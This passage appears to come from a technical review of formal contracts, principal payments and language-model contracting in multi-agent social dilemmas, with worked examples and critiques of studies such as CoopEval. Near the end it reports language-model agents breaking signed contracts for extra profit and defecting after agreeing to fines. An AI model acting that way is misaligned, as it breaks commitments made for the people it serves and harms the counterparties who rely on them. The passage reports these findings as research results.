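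With a fine of $\theta$, an agent eats a sparse apple only if $1 - x/n - \theta$ is positive, which means $x$ is below $n(1-\theta)$. Setting $\theta = 1 - 1/n$ makes this limit 1, so the agent eats whenever eating benefits the group. The ideal fine in this model is 0.5 for two agents, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

Fines in the experiments can be as high as 10. Any fine above 1 stops agents from eating in sparse patches, even near the end of an episode, when nothing has time to grow back and uneaten apples are wasted. If MOCA draws fines evenly, nine out of ten are above 1, so only about 900 of roughly 9,000 practice episodes have a fine low enough to leave the agents a choice.

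High fines can also teach an untrained agent to avoid apples in general. At the average fine of 5, an agent that can't yet tell sparse patches from dense ones loses reward by eating if more than a fifth of its apples come from sparse patches. A group of eight would destroy its orchard without some restraint, so even a crude contract can help it. A group of two has less to gain, and the reward lost while learning can easily exceed the benefit. The paper's results don't show which of these effects was responsible, and two-agent Harvest is a single comparison with five runs per method.

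Harvest also lacked the original game's beam for temporarily removing rivals. Leaving out the beam gives a cleaner test of contracts, since agents have to solve the problem by eating less. But it also removes the one remedy that selfish agents had found. In larger groups, contracts may therefore have a bigger advantage over separate training in this version than they would in the original game.

### Letting an ambulance through

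The contract in Emergency Merge pays for distance, although getting the ambulance through quickly is what matters to the group. In an invented example, each step of delay reduces a car's reward by 1 and the ambulance's by 100. A car that lets the ambulance go first loses 4 steps and saves the ambulance 3, so welfare rises by 296. The car is then 2 units behind when the ambulance goes through.

At a payment of $p$ per unit, the car earns $2p$ by yielding, so it yields if $p$ is above 2. The ambulance saves 300, so it would pay up to 150 per unit. Almost any payment from 0 to 100 therefore leaves both better off, provided the car stays 2 units behind.

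But the car can earn more by dropping back further. If each extra unit of distance delays it by one step, it loses 1 and gains $p$ per unit. At a payment of 50, a car that dropped back to 10 units would collect 500, which is more than the ambulance saved. An ambulance that foresaw this would refuse the contract or propose a much lower payment. At a payment of 3, if the car drops back 8 more units, the ambulance pays only another 24 and welfare falls by 8 out of 296.

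So the contract doesn't reward quite the right thing, but a low payment still achieves nearly all of the gain. A selfish ambulance has good reason to choose a low payment, because the ambulance is the one that pays. In Cleanup, by contrast, a selfish proposer may choose a payment that is too low for the group, as in the earlier example with three payments.

### Beating a single controller

In some experiments, agents with contracts earned more in total than agents under joint training, where a single controller picks every agent's actions. The controller could have made the agents act exactly as they do under a contract and get the same total, so it must have failed to find the best joint policy in the time available.

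The number of joint actions the controller must choose among grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has eight actions, there are 64 combinations for two agents, 4,096 for four and about 16.8 million for eight. The controller also learns only from the total reward, so if one of eight agents does something useful, the effect is mixed with changes in the other seven agents' rewards. When the agents' rewards vary independently and by similar amounts, the standard deviation of the total for eight agents is about 2.8 times that of one agent's reward.

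Under a contract, each agent learns from its own reward, and in Cleanup an agent that removes a piece of waste receives a transfer in the same step. The controller receives no reward until apples have grown and an agent has eaten them, by which time it is hard to tell whose cleaning helped. A contract wouldn't change this, because the controller learns from the total reward, in which the transfers cancel out.

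Contracts can thus help learners both by changing what is in an agent's interest and by making it easier for the agent to notice the effects of its actions. The comparison with joint training is evidence of the second effect, since a controller that maximises total reward has no conflict of interest to resolve.

This also makes the comparison with separate training harder to interpret. Separately trained agents in Cleanup have a weak incentive to clean, and they also get no immediate signal that cleaning is useful. An experiment could separate the two effects by training agents on the group's total reward plus a small bonus for each piece of waste an agent removes. These agents would have no conflict of interest but would get the same kind of immediate feedback as agents under a contract. If they did much better than agents trained on the total alone, the feedback would account for a good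 part of the contracts' success.

### How far the theorem covers these games

The theorem that every equilibrium is efficient has little bearing on these experiments. It requires a contract for every possible pattern of transfers up to a certain size, which in Cleanup is at least 100 apples' worth of reward. The contracts tested there transfer at most 0.2 in reward per piece of waste, and the transfers can't depend on anything else. They also lack the signing payments that make a selfish proposer choose the contract with the highest welfare.

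A contract space can be good enough without meeting the theorem's conditions. In Public Goods, contracts specified by a single number are enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with three or more agents, they would be enough if the number's maximum were slightly higher. Cleanup and Harvest are too complicated to check by hand.

In narrow contract spaces like the ones tested, perfect exploration wouldn't get agents out of the bad equilibrium with a lone cooperator, because no agent would gain by changing its behavior alone. This is a counterexample to the view of Haupt and colleagues that poor exploration is the only obstacle to a good contract.

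### Repeating the tests with other rewards

All of these results come from the team that designed the method, but its code is public. The documentation covers Cleanup, Harvest and the merging game, with ready-made configurations for two, four and eight agents. It doesn't list the two single-move games or mention gifting, so checking those results would require building more. The configurations for the full set of runs use the image versions of Cleanup and Harvest, which may be a harder test than the published one and so worth running too. The code supports at most eight agents, and larger groups remain an open question that Christoffersen names as a direction for future work.

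One simple variation would be to multiply all the rewards in a game by the same number. This doesn't affect which policies are best, but methods that rely on incentives of a fixed size can fail. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem for peer incentives, an approach in which agents reward or penalise each other as they learn. One existing method, in which each agent learns how much to reward the others, reached a high level of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but lost it when the payoffs changed scale. Another method uses tokens of a fixed value. Altmann and colleagues calculate that a token must be worth at least 1 in the version of the game with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2. If all the payoffs were ten times as large, it would have to be worth at least 10.

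The tested contracts have a milder form of the same weakness, because the proposer can adjust the fine only up to a maximum. In the two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, the fine has to be above 1 and can go up to 2. If the rewards tripled, it would have to be above 3, and no allowed contract would work. Even if the range included a high enough fine, the agents could respond badly to it, because MOCA freezes their play before they learn to negotiate. If the rewards changed after that point, they would respond to each fine in the way that suited the old rewards.

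Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, sets the size of the payment from the agents' rewards. An agent whose last step went at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference, which changes both agents' rewards.

Suppose A keeps defecting against B, which cooperates, so A gets 0 and B gets −3 each time. B sends back −3 − 0 = −3, which swaps their rewards, leaving A with −3 and B with 0. A formal contract with a fine of 3 would give the same result. If all payoffs doubled, the transfer would double too. Altmann and colleagues prove that their method gives agents an incentive to cooperate in the general Prisoner's Dilemma, but they don't claim that learners will always converge on cooperation.

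However, DRIVE depends on agents following the procedure honestly. If B said its average was −10, it would send back −10 and end up with 7. Payments under a formal contract depend on what agents do, as measured by the environment, so an agent can't raise its income by misreporting its rewards. A designer could combine the two ideas by setting the range of contracts relative to the game's rewards, for example by allowing fines of up to three times what an agent gains by defecting. Somebody would then have to measure that gain, which is easy in a table of four outcomes and much harder in Cleanup.

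## Payments set by a principal

A principal offers agents payments that depend on what happens in a game and leaves them to decide how to act. To match the payments to the game's rewards, it first has to find out what the agents stand to gain. The principal is usually not a player in the game, whereas the proposer of a formal contract is.

### Who pays and who can refuse

The right-hand column below describes the principal in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper that tests the idea in a social dilemma.

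| | Formal contract | Outside principal |
|---|---|---|
| **Who makes the offer** | One of the players | A party outside the game |
| **Who funds the payments** | The players | The principal |
| **Sum of payments among the players** | Zero | Zero or more |
| **Whose goal the offer serves** | The proposer's own reward | The principal's goal, here high welfare at low cost |
| **How an agent declines** | It votes against the contract | It ignores the offer and acts as it likes |
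| **When the offer comes** | Once, before play | At every step |

Other principals, such as the greedy one that Tłuczek and colleagues tested, aim for profit instead.

In the 2024 model, payments can't be negative, a condition economists call limited liability. A single agent therefore doesn't need a vote, because it can always act as if the principal weren't there and lose nothing. Limited liability protects agents less when there are several of them, since a principal could pay one agent to do something that hurts another.

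### One principal and one agent

The 2024 paper begins with a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with one agent. In each state, the principal offers a contract that lists a payment for every possible outcome. The agent sees the contract and picks an action. The outcome determines the payment and the next state. The principal sees the outcome but not the action.

In the paper's example, making an effort costs the agent 0.8 and leads to a good outcome 90% of the time. Without effort, the good outcome still happens 10% of the time. It is worth about 1.56 to the principal. If the principal pays $b$ for a good outcome, effort is worthwhile for the agent when

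$$0.9b - 0.8 \ge 0.1b,$$

so the smallest sufficient payment is 1. The principal then expects $0.9 \times 0.56 \approx 0.5$, and the agent expects $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$. The agent comes out ahead because an idle agent would sometimes get lucky and collect the payment anyway. If the principal could observe effort directly, it could pay 0.8 for it and leave the agent with no gain.

The example has two such stages in a row. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the principal offers a payment of 1 in each stage and has an expected total payoff of 1. It could raise this to 1.04 by threatening to pay nothing in the second stage if the first went badly. The threat would give the agent an extra reason to try hard in the first stage, so a payment of 0.9 would be enough there. But once the first stage had gone badly, the principal would do better to pay in the second, so the threat is empty, like the one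 in the toy version of Cleanup. It would also punish an agent that had tried hard and been unlucky.

### Taking turns to improve

To find the equilibrium, the two parties take turns:

1. The principal starts by offering nothing in any state.
2. The agent works out its best policy, given the payments it expects in later states.
3. The principal works out its best contracts, given how the agent responds.
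4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the contracts stop changing.

If the game lasts $T$ steps, this procedure reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most $T+1$ rounds. The parties reach equilibrium choices for the last step first, because there are no later steps to consider. They can then do the same for the second-to-last step, and so on back to the start. The proof assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers.

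If the game has no last step, the procedure can cycle without converging. In another example from the paper, an agent in the first of two states can make an effort, at a cost of 1, to move to the second. A payment of 1.25 for arriving there looks sufficient. But once the principal offers it, staying in the first state becomes more valuable, because even an idle agent moves by chance and gets paid 10% of the time. Leaving now means giving up future chances of payment, so the agent would need 1.65 to make the effort. The move is worth only 1.5 to the principal, so it withdraws the offer, after which 1.25 looks sufficient again. This can't happen if the principal observes actions, because one round is then enough even if the game never ends.

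In practice the researchers replaced the exact calculations with neural networks. Even a small underpayment can then be a serious mistake, because the agent may switch to a different action. In tests on three randomly generated games with 1,023 states each, the principal chose the right action to pay for in about 90% of states. It still earned within 2% of the optimum, so its mistakes were probably in states that rarely came up or mattered little.

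### The cheapest way to get cooperation

When there are several agents, the principal in the 2024 paper weights a point of welfare ten times as heavily as a point it pays out, so it puts finding the best joint behaviour ahead of minimising its payments.

The paper illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If the principal pays each agent 1 when both cooperate, neither gains by defecting alone. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and learners may well end up there. The forcing contract in the proof of the efficiency theorem has the same problem.

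The paper's answer is to demand payments that make cooperation at least as good whatever the other agent does. This requires a further payment of 2 to an agent that cooperates alone:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 + 1, 3 + 1 | 0 + 2, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 + 2 | 2, 2 |

If both agents cooperate, the principal doesn't make the payment of 2, because neither is cooperating alone. It still makes the two payments of 1, spending 2 to raise the agents' combined reward from the game from 4 to 6, so the subsidy equals the gain. A formal contract with a fine slightly above 2 would also make cooperation the better choice in every case, and no reward would be transferred while both cooperated. Limited liability rules out fines, so the principal has to keep paying for as long as it wants the agents to cooperate.

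In longer games, the exact minimum payment for one agent depends on everything the others might do later, which is far more than a network can take into account. The researchers simplified this by assuming that each agent either always follows the principal or always ignores it. The principal recommends an action to each agent and, if the agent takes it, pays the agent what it would otherwise lose by complying.

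### The test in the Coin Game

The researchers tested this in the Coin Game, where coins are worth most to the agent of the same colour, using a 7 by 7 grid and 50-step episodes. They first trained the principal together with a pair of agents, using the agents' own value estimates to set the payments. They then froze the principal's policy and trained two new agents from scratch, each to maximise only its own income.

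The new agents achieved nearly as much welfare as agents trained to maximise it. The principal paid out just over 30% of welfare to achieve this, and the agents followed its recommendations in about 80% to 90% of states.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple payment rule by hand, modelled on formal contracts. Each time an agent collected a coin, the other received a fixed share of its value. They set the share so that the rule cost exactly as much as the learned payments, but welfare was considerably lower. A fixed share pays too much in some states and too little in others. For example, if a red coin appears next to the red agent and far from the blue one, the payment to the blue agent changes nothing.

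This is good evidence that a principal can use a limited budget better by learning when to pay, but weaker evidence against formal contracts, because the hand-written rule adds reward from outside and the agents neither propose it nor vote on it. A contract that split all rewards equally between the two agents would align their interests completely and need no budget. A fine for taking the other agent's coins would also discourage selfish behaviour, though a designer would have to know in advance what to fine, as in the original tests of formal contracts.

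The result was also less robust than it appeared in the main experiment. On a 3 by 3 grid with 20-step episodes, the learned payments did no better than the fixed share, and the new agents found policies that earned 5% to 10% more than following the recommendations. When both budgets were raised by 10% of welfare to allow a margin for error, the learned payments reached the optimum, while the fixed share still fell short. Training the new agents separately exposed the problem, which had not been visible in the first phase.

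### Recruiting cleaners

A principal doesn't need money of its own if it can tax some players to pay others. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2024), the principal chooses how many agents to recruit as well as the payments.

The principal may choose only designs under which every original agent earns at least as much as before and every recruit earns at least a set minimum. Nobody votes on the result, so these constraints substitute for consent, although the principal itself checks them.

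Testing a design means training a whole group of agents under it, so the researchers can test only a few. Their method fits a statistical model to the designs tried so far. For each untried design, the model predicts how well the group would do and how likely the design is to meet the constraints. The method sets aside any design that another beats on both counts, then tries whichever remaining design should be most informative. It therefore still considers some designs that risk breaking the constraints, which makes sense if the best design leaves some agents barely willing to take part, as the best contract does in the efficiency theorem.

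In a conference abstract with the same title, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the method in Cleanup. The game started with five harvesters, and the principal could recruit up to five cleaners and pay them by taxing the harvesters. Each cleaner had to earn at least 0. The researchers ran the search with five random seeds, trying 20 designs each time. The best design recruited all five cleaners and set the tax at 0.04.

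| | No recruits | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| **Return per harvester** | 30.27 | 49.96 |
| **Return per cleaner** | – | 0.28 |

Each harvester gained 19.69, or 65%, while each cleaner gained 0.28. The five cleaners together received 1.4% of the total gain, although the harvesters' gain depended on the cleaners' work. The principal had no reason to pay the cleaners more, since its goal was the performance of the whole system and their minimum was 0. The 0.28 was also estimated from noisy training runs, and a small error could mean that the cleaners would have been better off staying away.

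The best design adds a tax and doubles the number of agents, so comparing it with the baseline does not separate the two effects. A test with the same ten agents and no tax would show how much the payments contributed. The principal also hires its recruits as cleaners, whereas agents under a formal contract have to decide among themselves who goes to the river. The search has to train new agents for every design, 100 times over the five seeds, while MOCA trains one group to play under any contract in its contract space.

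### Payments down a tree

In both studies, whoever sets the payments has privileged access to either the agents' value estimates or their returns during training. *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) shows how a player can learn what to pay without such access.

The players form a tree, as when a firm hires contractors who hire subcontractors. Each player's reward depends on its own action and the actions of its children, the players directly below it. In every round, a parent recommends an action to each child and offers a payment for taking it. The child can choose a different action, but then it forgoes the payment.

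Suppose a child's favourite action gives it 0.7 and its parent 0.1, while another action gives the child 0.4 and the parent 0.9. The smallest payment sufficient for the child to choose the second action is the amount it gives up by switching, $0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3$. After paying this, the parent keeps 0.6 instead of 0.1, the child still gets 0.7, and their total rises from 0.8 to 1.3.

The parent has to cover the child's loss exactly, so it recommends the second action only if the two gain overall. A grandparent likewise has to compensate the parent for any loss, including changes in what the parent pays the child, so its best choice is also best for all three. Scheid and colleagues prove that the whole tree reaches the highest possible welfare if every player knows the cheapest payments and responds optimally. The reasoning resembles that of the efficiency theorem for formal contracts, but here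 each player deals only with its neighbours.

### Finding the price by trial and error

A parent observes its own reward and its children's actions, but not their rewards, so it uses binary search to find the price. In the example, the child accepts the first offer of 0.5 and refuses the second, 0.25. The parent then offers 0.375 and 0.3125, and the child accepts both. After these four offers, the price must be between 0.25 and 0.3125.

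The child is learning too and sometimes makes mistakes, so the parent repeats each offer for many rounds and measures how often the child accepts. The parent also waits until its children have had time to learn, so learning spreads from the bottom of the tree to the top. When the search ends, the parent adds a small bonus to each payment so that the recommended action is clearly the best one for the child. It then runs a standard algorithm to find which combination of its own action and its children's actions is best after subtracting the payments.

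Scheid and colleagues prove that the average loss of welfare per round goes to zero over time. The guarantee weakens quickly towards the top, though. For a player in layer $d$, counting from the bottom, the bound on its average loss after $T$ rounds shrinks roughly like

$$T^{-1/(2d^2)}.$$

To halve this bound, a player in the bottom layer needs 4 times as many rounds, one in the second layer 256 times as many, and one in the third about 262,000 times as many. The proof also requires a large $T$. With $D$ layers, $B$ children per parent and $K$ actions per player, the condition is

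$$\log T \ge D^2 \log(4BK \log T).$$

The accompanying test had 13 players in three layers, with three children per parent and five actions per player. For a tree of that size, the condition holds only for about $10^{33}$ rounds or more. Learners may do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The method shows that a payer can learn how much others need to be paid just by making offers and watching how they respond. A proposer of a formal contract needs similar information to set the signing payments.

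However, the search works only if the children respond honestly. Scheid and colleagues assume that players don't try to manipulate each other. In the example, the second action is worth up to 0.8 to the parent, so a child that refused everything below 0.75 during the search could push the price up to about 0.75. It would give up a few early payments and then earn about 1.15 per round instead of 0.7.

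The tree also avoids the free-riding among payers that the unanimity rule has to prevent in Cleanup. Each child has only one parent, so that parent gets the whole benefit of paying the child.

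## Contracts written by language models

A parent in the tree must make many offers to learn what its children will accept, and MOCA's agents practise for about 9,000 episodes before they vote on a contract. A language model can instead read the terms, compare them with the rules of the game, and sign or refuse before it has played. It can also draft the terms, whereas the proposers in the original experiments only picked a number from a range. But a model can misjudge the effects of its own terms, as the models in Huang and colleagues' fishery did when they set caps far too low.

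### Early experiments

*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2023) extended contracting from reinforcement learners to language models. The agents faced social dilemmas in Minecraft and negotiated in plain language. In one published transcript, an agent accepts a contract that leaves it with 37 emeralds and its partner with 41, because the partner will have extra mining to do. The preliminary results suggested that contracts helped.

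In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 agents play three of the games from the original experiments. The researchers fixed the wording of each contract, and a randomly chosen agent filled in the amount. In a text version of Harvest with four players and 20 rounds, a fine for eating apples in sparse areas raised the total reward from 10.32 to 13.72. The apples lasted 18 rounds on average, compared with 13 without contracts. Each average comes from only five runs.

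Other details of the study are harder to trust. It reports that contracts raised the players' total payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 20 to 60, but under the payoffs in its sample prompt, two players can earn at most 40 together. The main text also describes unanimous consent, while the sample prompt for Public Goods requires only a majority.

The GPT-4 agents in Harvest did worse when they could also choose whom to contract with and for how long. Haupt and colleagues found that richer contract spaces raise welfare, but these agents couldn't make good use of the extra choices. Several times, they also agreed to a fine for eating nearby apples, then ate the apples and paid it.

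### How CoopEval works

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, let models write the payments themselves and compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The prompt told every model to maximise its own points. The models played in every possible combination, three times each, in four games:

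- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
- **Public Goods:** three players each keep a point or contribute it. The contributions grow by half, and all three share them equally.
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both get that amount. Otherwise the lower bidder gets its own price plus 2, and the higher bidder gets the lower price minus 2. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
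- **Trust:** the first player decides whether to entrust more money to the second, whose business quadruples it. At the same time, the second decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only the first cooperates, it gets 0 and the second gets 20. If only the second does, the first gets 6 and the second 2.

With contracts, each game has four steps:

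1. Every model proposes a contract by writing one whole number for each action. A player that chooses the action receives that amount from the others in equal shares, or pays it to them if the number is negative. The same numbers apply to all players.
2. The models see all the proposals and approve as many as they like. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and the program breaks ties at random.
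3. Each model decides whether to sign the winning contract. A single refusal cancels it.
4. The models play, and if all of them have signed, the program adds the payments to their points.

For example, a contract with 0 for cooperating and −2 for defecting is a fine of 2. As with the formal contracts in Cleanup, a player can choose any action after signing but can't avoid the payment.

Mediation uses the same proposals and approval vote to choose a mediator, which plays for anyone who delegates to it. Its action depends on how many players delegate. Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players meet new partners and see what those partners did in recent rounds. A second version, Reputation+, also shows what the partners' earlier partners did.

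### The scores

Tewolde and colleagues rescale the points so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column below gives their overall averages. The other columns give their average payoffs in each game, converted to the same scale.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
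| **Reputation+** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| **Reputation** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods, each extra cooperator adds the same amount to the total, so the score equals the share of cooperative choices. With contracts, the models cooperated 84% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 88% in Public Goods.

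Without any mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated much. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games, but here the newer models defected whether or not they reasoned.

Contracts have the highest average, but almost all of their lead over mediation comes from Public Goods. The two are close in the other three games, and contracts come third in Trust, behind repetition and mediation.

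Contracts' lead over mediation and repetition also depended on the mix of models, appearing mainly when some of them were poor at the game. In a simulated population where models that earned more became more common, the average rose to 0.999 with contracts, 1.000 with mediation and 0.992 with repetition as the weaker models declined. Without a mechanism, it fell to 0.021.

### Where the contracts failed

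A contract can fail because its payments are too small, a player refuses it, or a player defects after signing. Tewolde and colleagues don't report how much loss each problem caused, but they give some evidence on each.

How hard it is to write a good contract depends on the game. Suppose a contract pays a player for the cooperative action (naming 5, in the Traveler's Dilemma) and nothing for any other. The smallest whole payment that removes every gain from defecting, whatever the others do, follows from the payoffs:

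| Game | Smallest sufficient payment |
|---|---|
| Public Goods | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 3 |
| Trust | 10 |

In Public Goods, defecting gains a player only half a point, so even the smallest payment more than offsets the gain, and 94% of proposals made cooperation weakly dominant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a payment of 1 leaves players indifferent, so a careful drafter would offer 2. There, 81% of proposals made cooperation weakly dominant, because Qwen's made mutual cooperation an equilibrium but not dominant. In Trust, the share of proposals that made mutual cooperation an equilibrium was only 50% to 67% for most models, but 83% for Claude.

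The figures for Trust probably make the proposals look worse than they were. The two players' total is 20 whenever the first entrusts the money, whether or not the second shares. A contract that pays 7 for cooperating is enough to persuade the first player, but the second still prefers to keep the returns, so they end up with 7 and 13. Both do better than the 4 they would get without a contract, and the total is as high as it can be, but the proposal counts as a failure in the test because the second player doesn't cooperate.

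Refusals were fairly rare. In every game except Trust, at least one contract won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and the players signed the winning contract even more often. But if 10% of the pairs in the Prisoner's Dilemma had failed to sign and then played as they did without a contract, that would account for more than half of the missing cooperation.

After signing, the models found it comparatively easy to choose an action, although GPT-4o and Qwen still defected occasionally. In Public Goods with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 it would get if everyone defected, while the group as a whole did well. Payments must therefore have moved points from Claude to other players. Claude's score varied greatly between repeats, so a few bad contracts may account for most of its losses. The paper describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

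### Are contracts easier to understand?

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts may work well because they have high "strategic legibility", meaning that a model can easily see what has changed and what to do about it. A contract states the new payments outright, whereas a model in the reputation games has to interpret other players' histories and guess how they will respond.

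Some of the evidence fits the legibility explanation. In the reputation games, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players, far more than under any other mechanism. Showing more history also made cooperation less common. However, no experiment in *CoopEval* isolates legibility, and there are at least two other explanations.

A contract can make cooperation the best choice whatever the others do. A model then doesn't need to predict their behaviour, whether or not the rules are written clearly. Repetition and reputation can't make cooperation the best choice in every case, and neither can any mediator in the games Trust and the Traveler's Dilemma.

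Contracts and mediation also include a vote, so one good proposal can make up for several bad ones, whereas under repetition every player has to find a good strategy for itself. Tewolde acknowledges that the procedure for choosing proposals may have influenced the results.

The Stag Hunt result also counts against the legibility explanation. Players in this game only need to coordinate on the better of two equilibria, yet contracts did worse than every other mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen each averaged 3.5 points out of a possible 5. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

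A cleaner test would give every model the same good contract, with no proposals or votes, and describe it either as a list of payments or as a table of final points. The incentives would be identical, so any difference in cooperation would come from how easy each version is to understand.

### A vote instead of a single offer

In the efficiency theorem for formal contracts, one proposer makes a single offer and takes the whole gain through signing payments. *CoopEval* has no signing payments, and its contracts can't name particular players. When everyone cooperates, the contract's payments cancel out, so the player that wrote it earns no more than the others.

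Trust is an exception because the two players have different roles. The second player could propose paying the first player 5, keep the returns and end up with 15. The approval vote gives some protection against this, since the first player can propose a better contract and withhold approval from the second player's. With a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the first player would have to accept 5 or go back to 4.

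The efficiency theorem doesn't predict these results, because *CoopEval* has several proposers and a very narrow contract space. Its players also sign simultaneously, so they could all keep refusing even if the space were rich. The scores are therefore not evidence for or against the theorem, whether they are high or fall below 1.

*CoopEval* proves a weaker theorem. If all players prefer an outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, a contract can support that outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The proof uses a contract under which each player that does its part receives a large payment from every other player. These payments cancel if all players do their part, and a player that alone failed to do so would be worse off.

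The theorem shows only that a good equilibrium exists. Tewolde and colleagues point out that rejecting every contract and defecting remains an equilibrium. The models rarely reached that outcome, which is encouraging, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

A signed contract can also leave a bad equilibrium in place. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a payment of 1 for naming 5 is enough to make both players naming 5 an equilibrium. But both naming 2 is still an equilibrium, because a player that switches to 5 gets 0 from the game plus the payment of 1, instead of 2. A payment of 3 would remove that equilibrium.

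### Contracts in longer games

All of these games end after one move, and Tewolde and colleagues leave sequential dilemmas to future work. In Cleanup or Harvest, a model would have to predict how a payment affects hundreds of later decisions. The text version of Harvest comes closest, but its agents chose only the size of a fine. Models have written fuller contracts in other sequential games, such as the fishery.

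Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares. Entering a square costs a chip of its colour, and one player starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. Reaching the goal brings 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over. Before moving, the players can negotiate a contract, which takes one of three forms:

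- **A list of squares** on which one player pays for the other. The program transfers the chips automatically, and a player that can't pay scores 0.
- **An agreement in plain language.** At every turn, another model rereads the negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
- **A transfer of points.** A player that reaches the goal gives the other up to 20 points.

The third form is closest to a formal contract. It is particularly useful on boards where only one player can reach the goal alone. That player already earns 70 and gains nothing from swapping chips one for one, because all leftover chips are worth the same. The other player gets 0 without a deal, so it has good reason to offer some of its points. Models performed poorly on these unequal boards. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did.

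*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) removed automatic enforcement. Two language models, acting as a customer and a caterer, negotiate a supply contract, then carry it out over several weeks while prices change and food spoils or gets lost on the way. When conditions were predictable, the models agreed on good contracts. In one very unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairs of models reached a contract that benefited both sides, and a simple negotiating rule did better. The models rarely specified what should happen if something went wrong unless the prompt told them to.

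The models broke signed contracts for extra profit in 16% to 90% of episodes, even when the terms were easy to meet. Instructions not to defect, or incentives like those an institution might provide, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models then earned considerably less.
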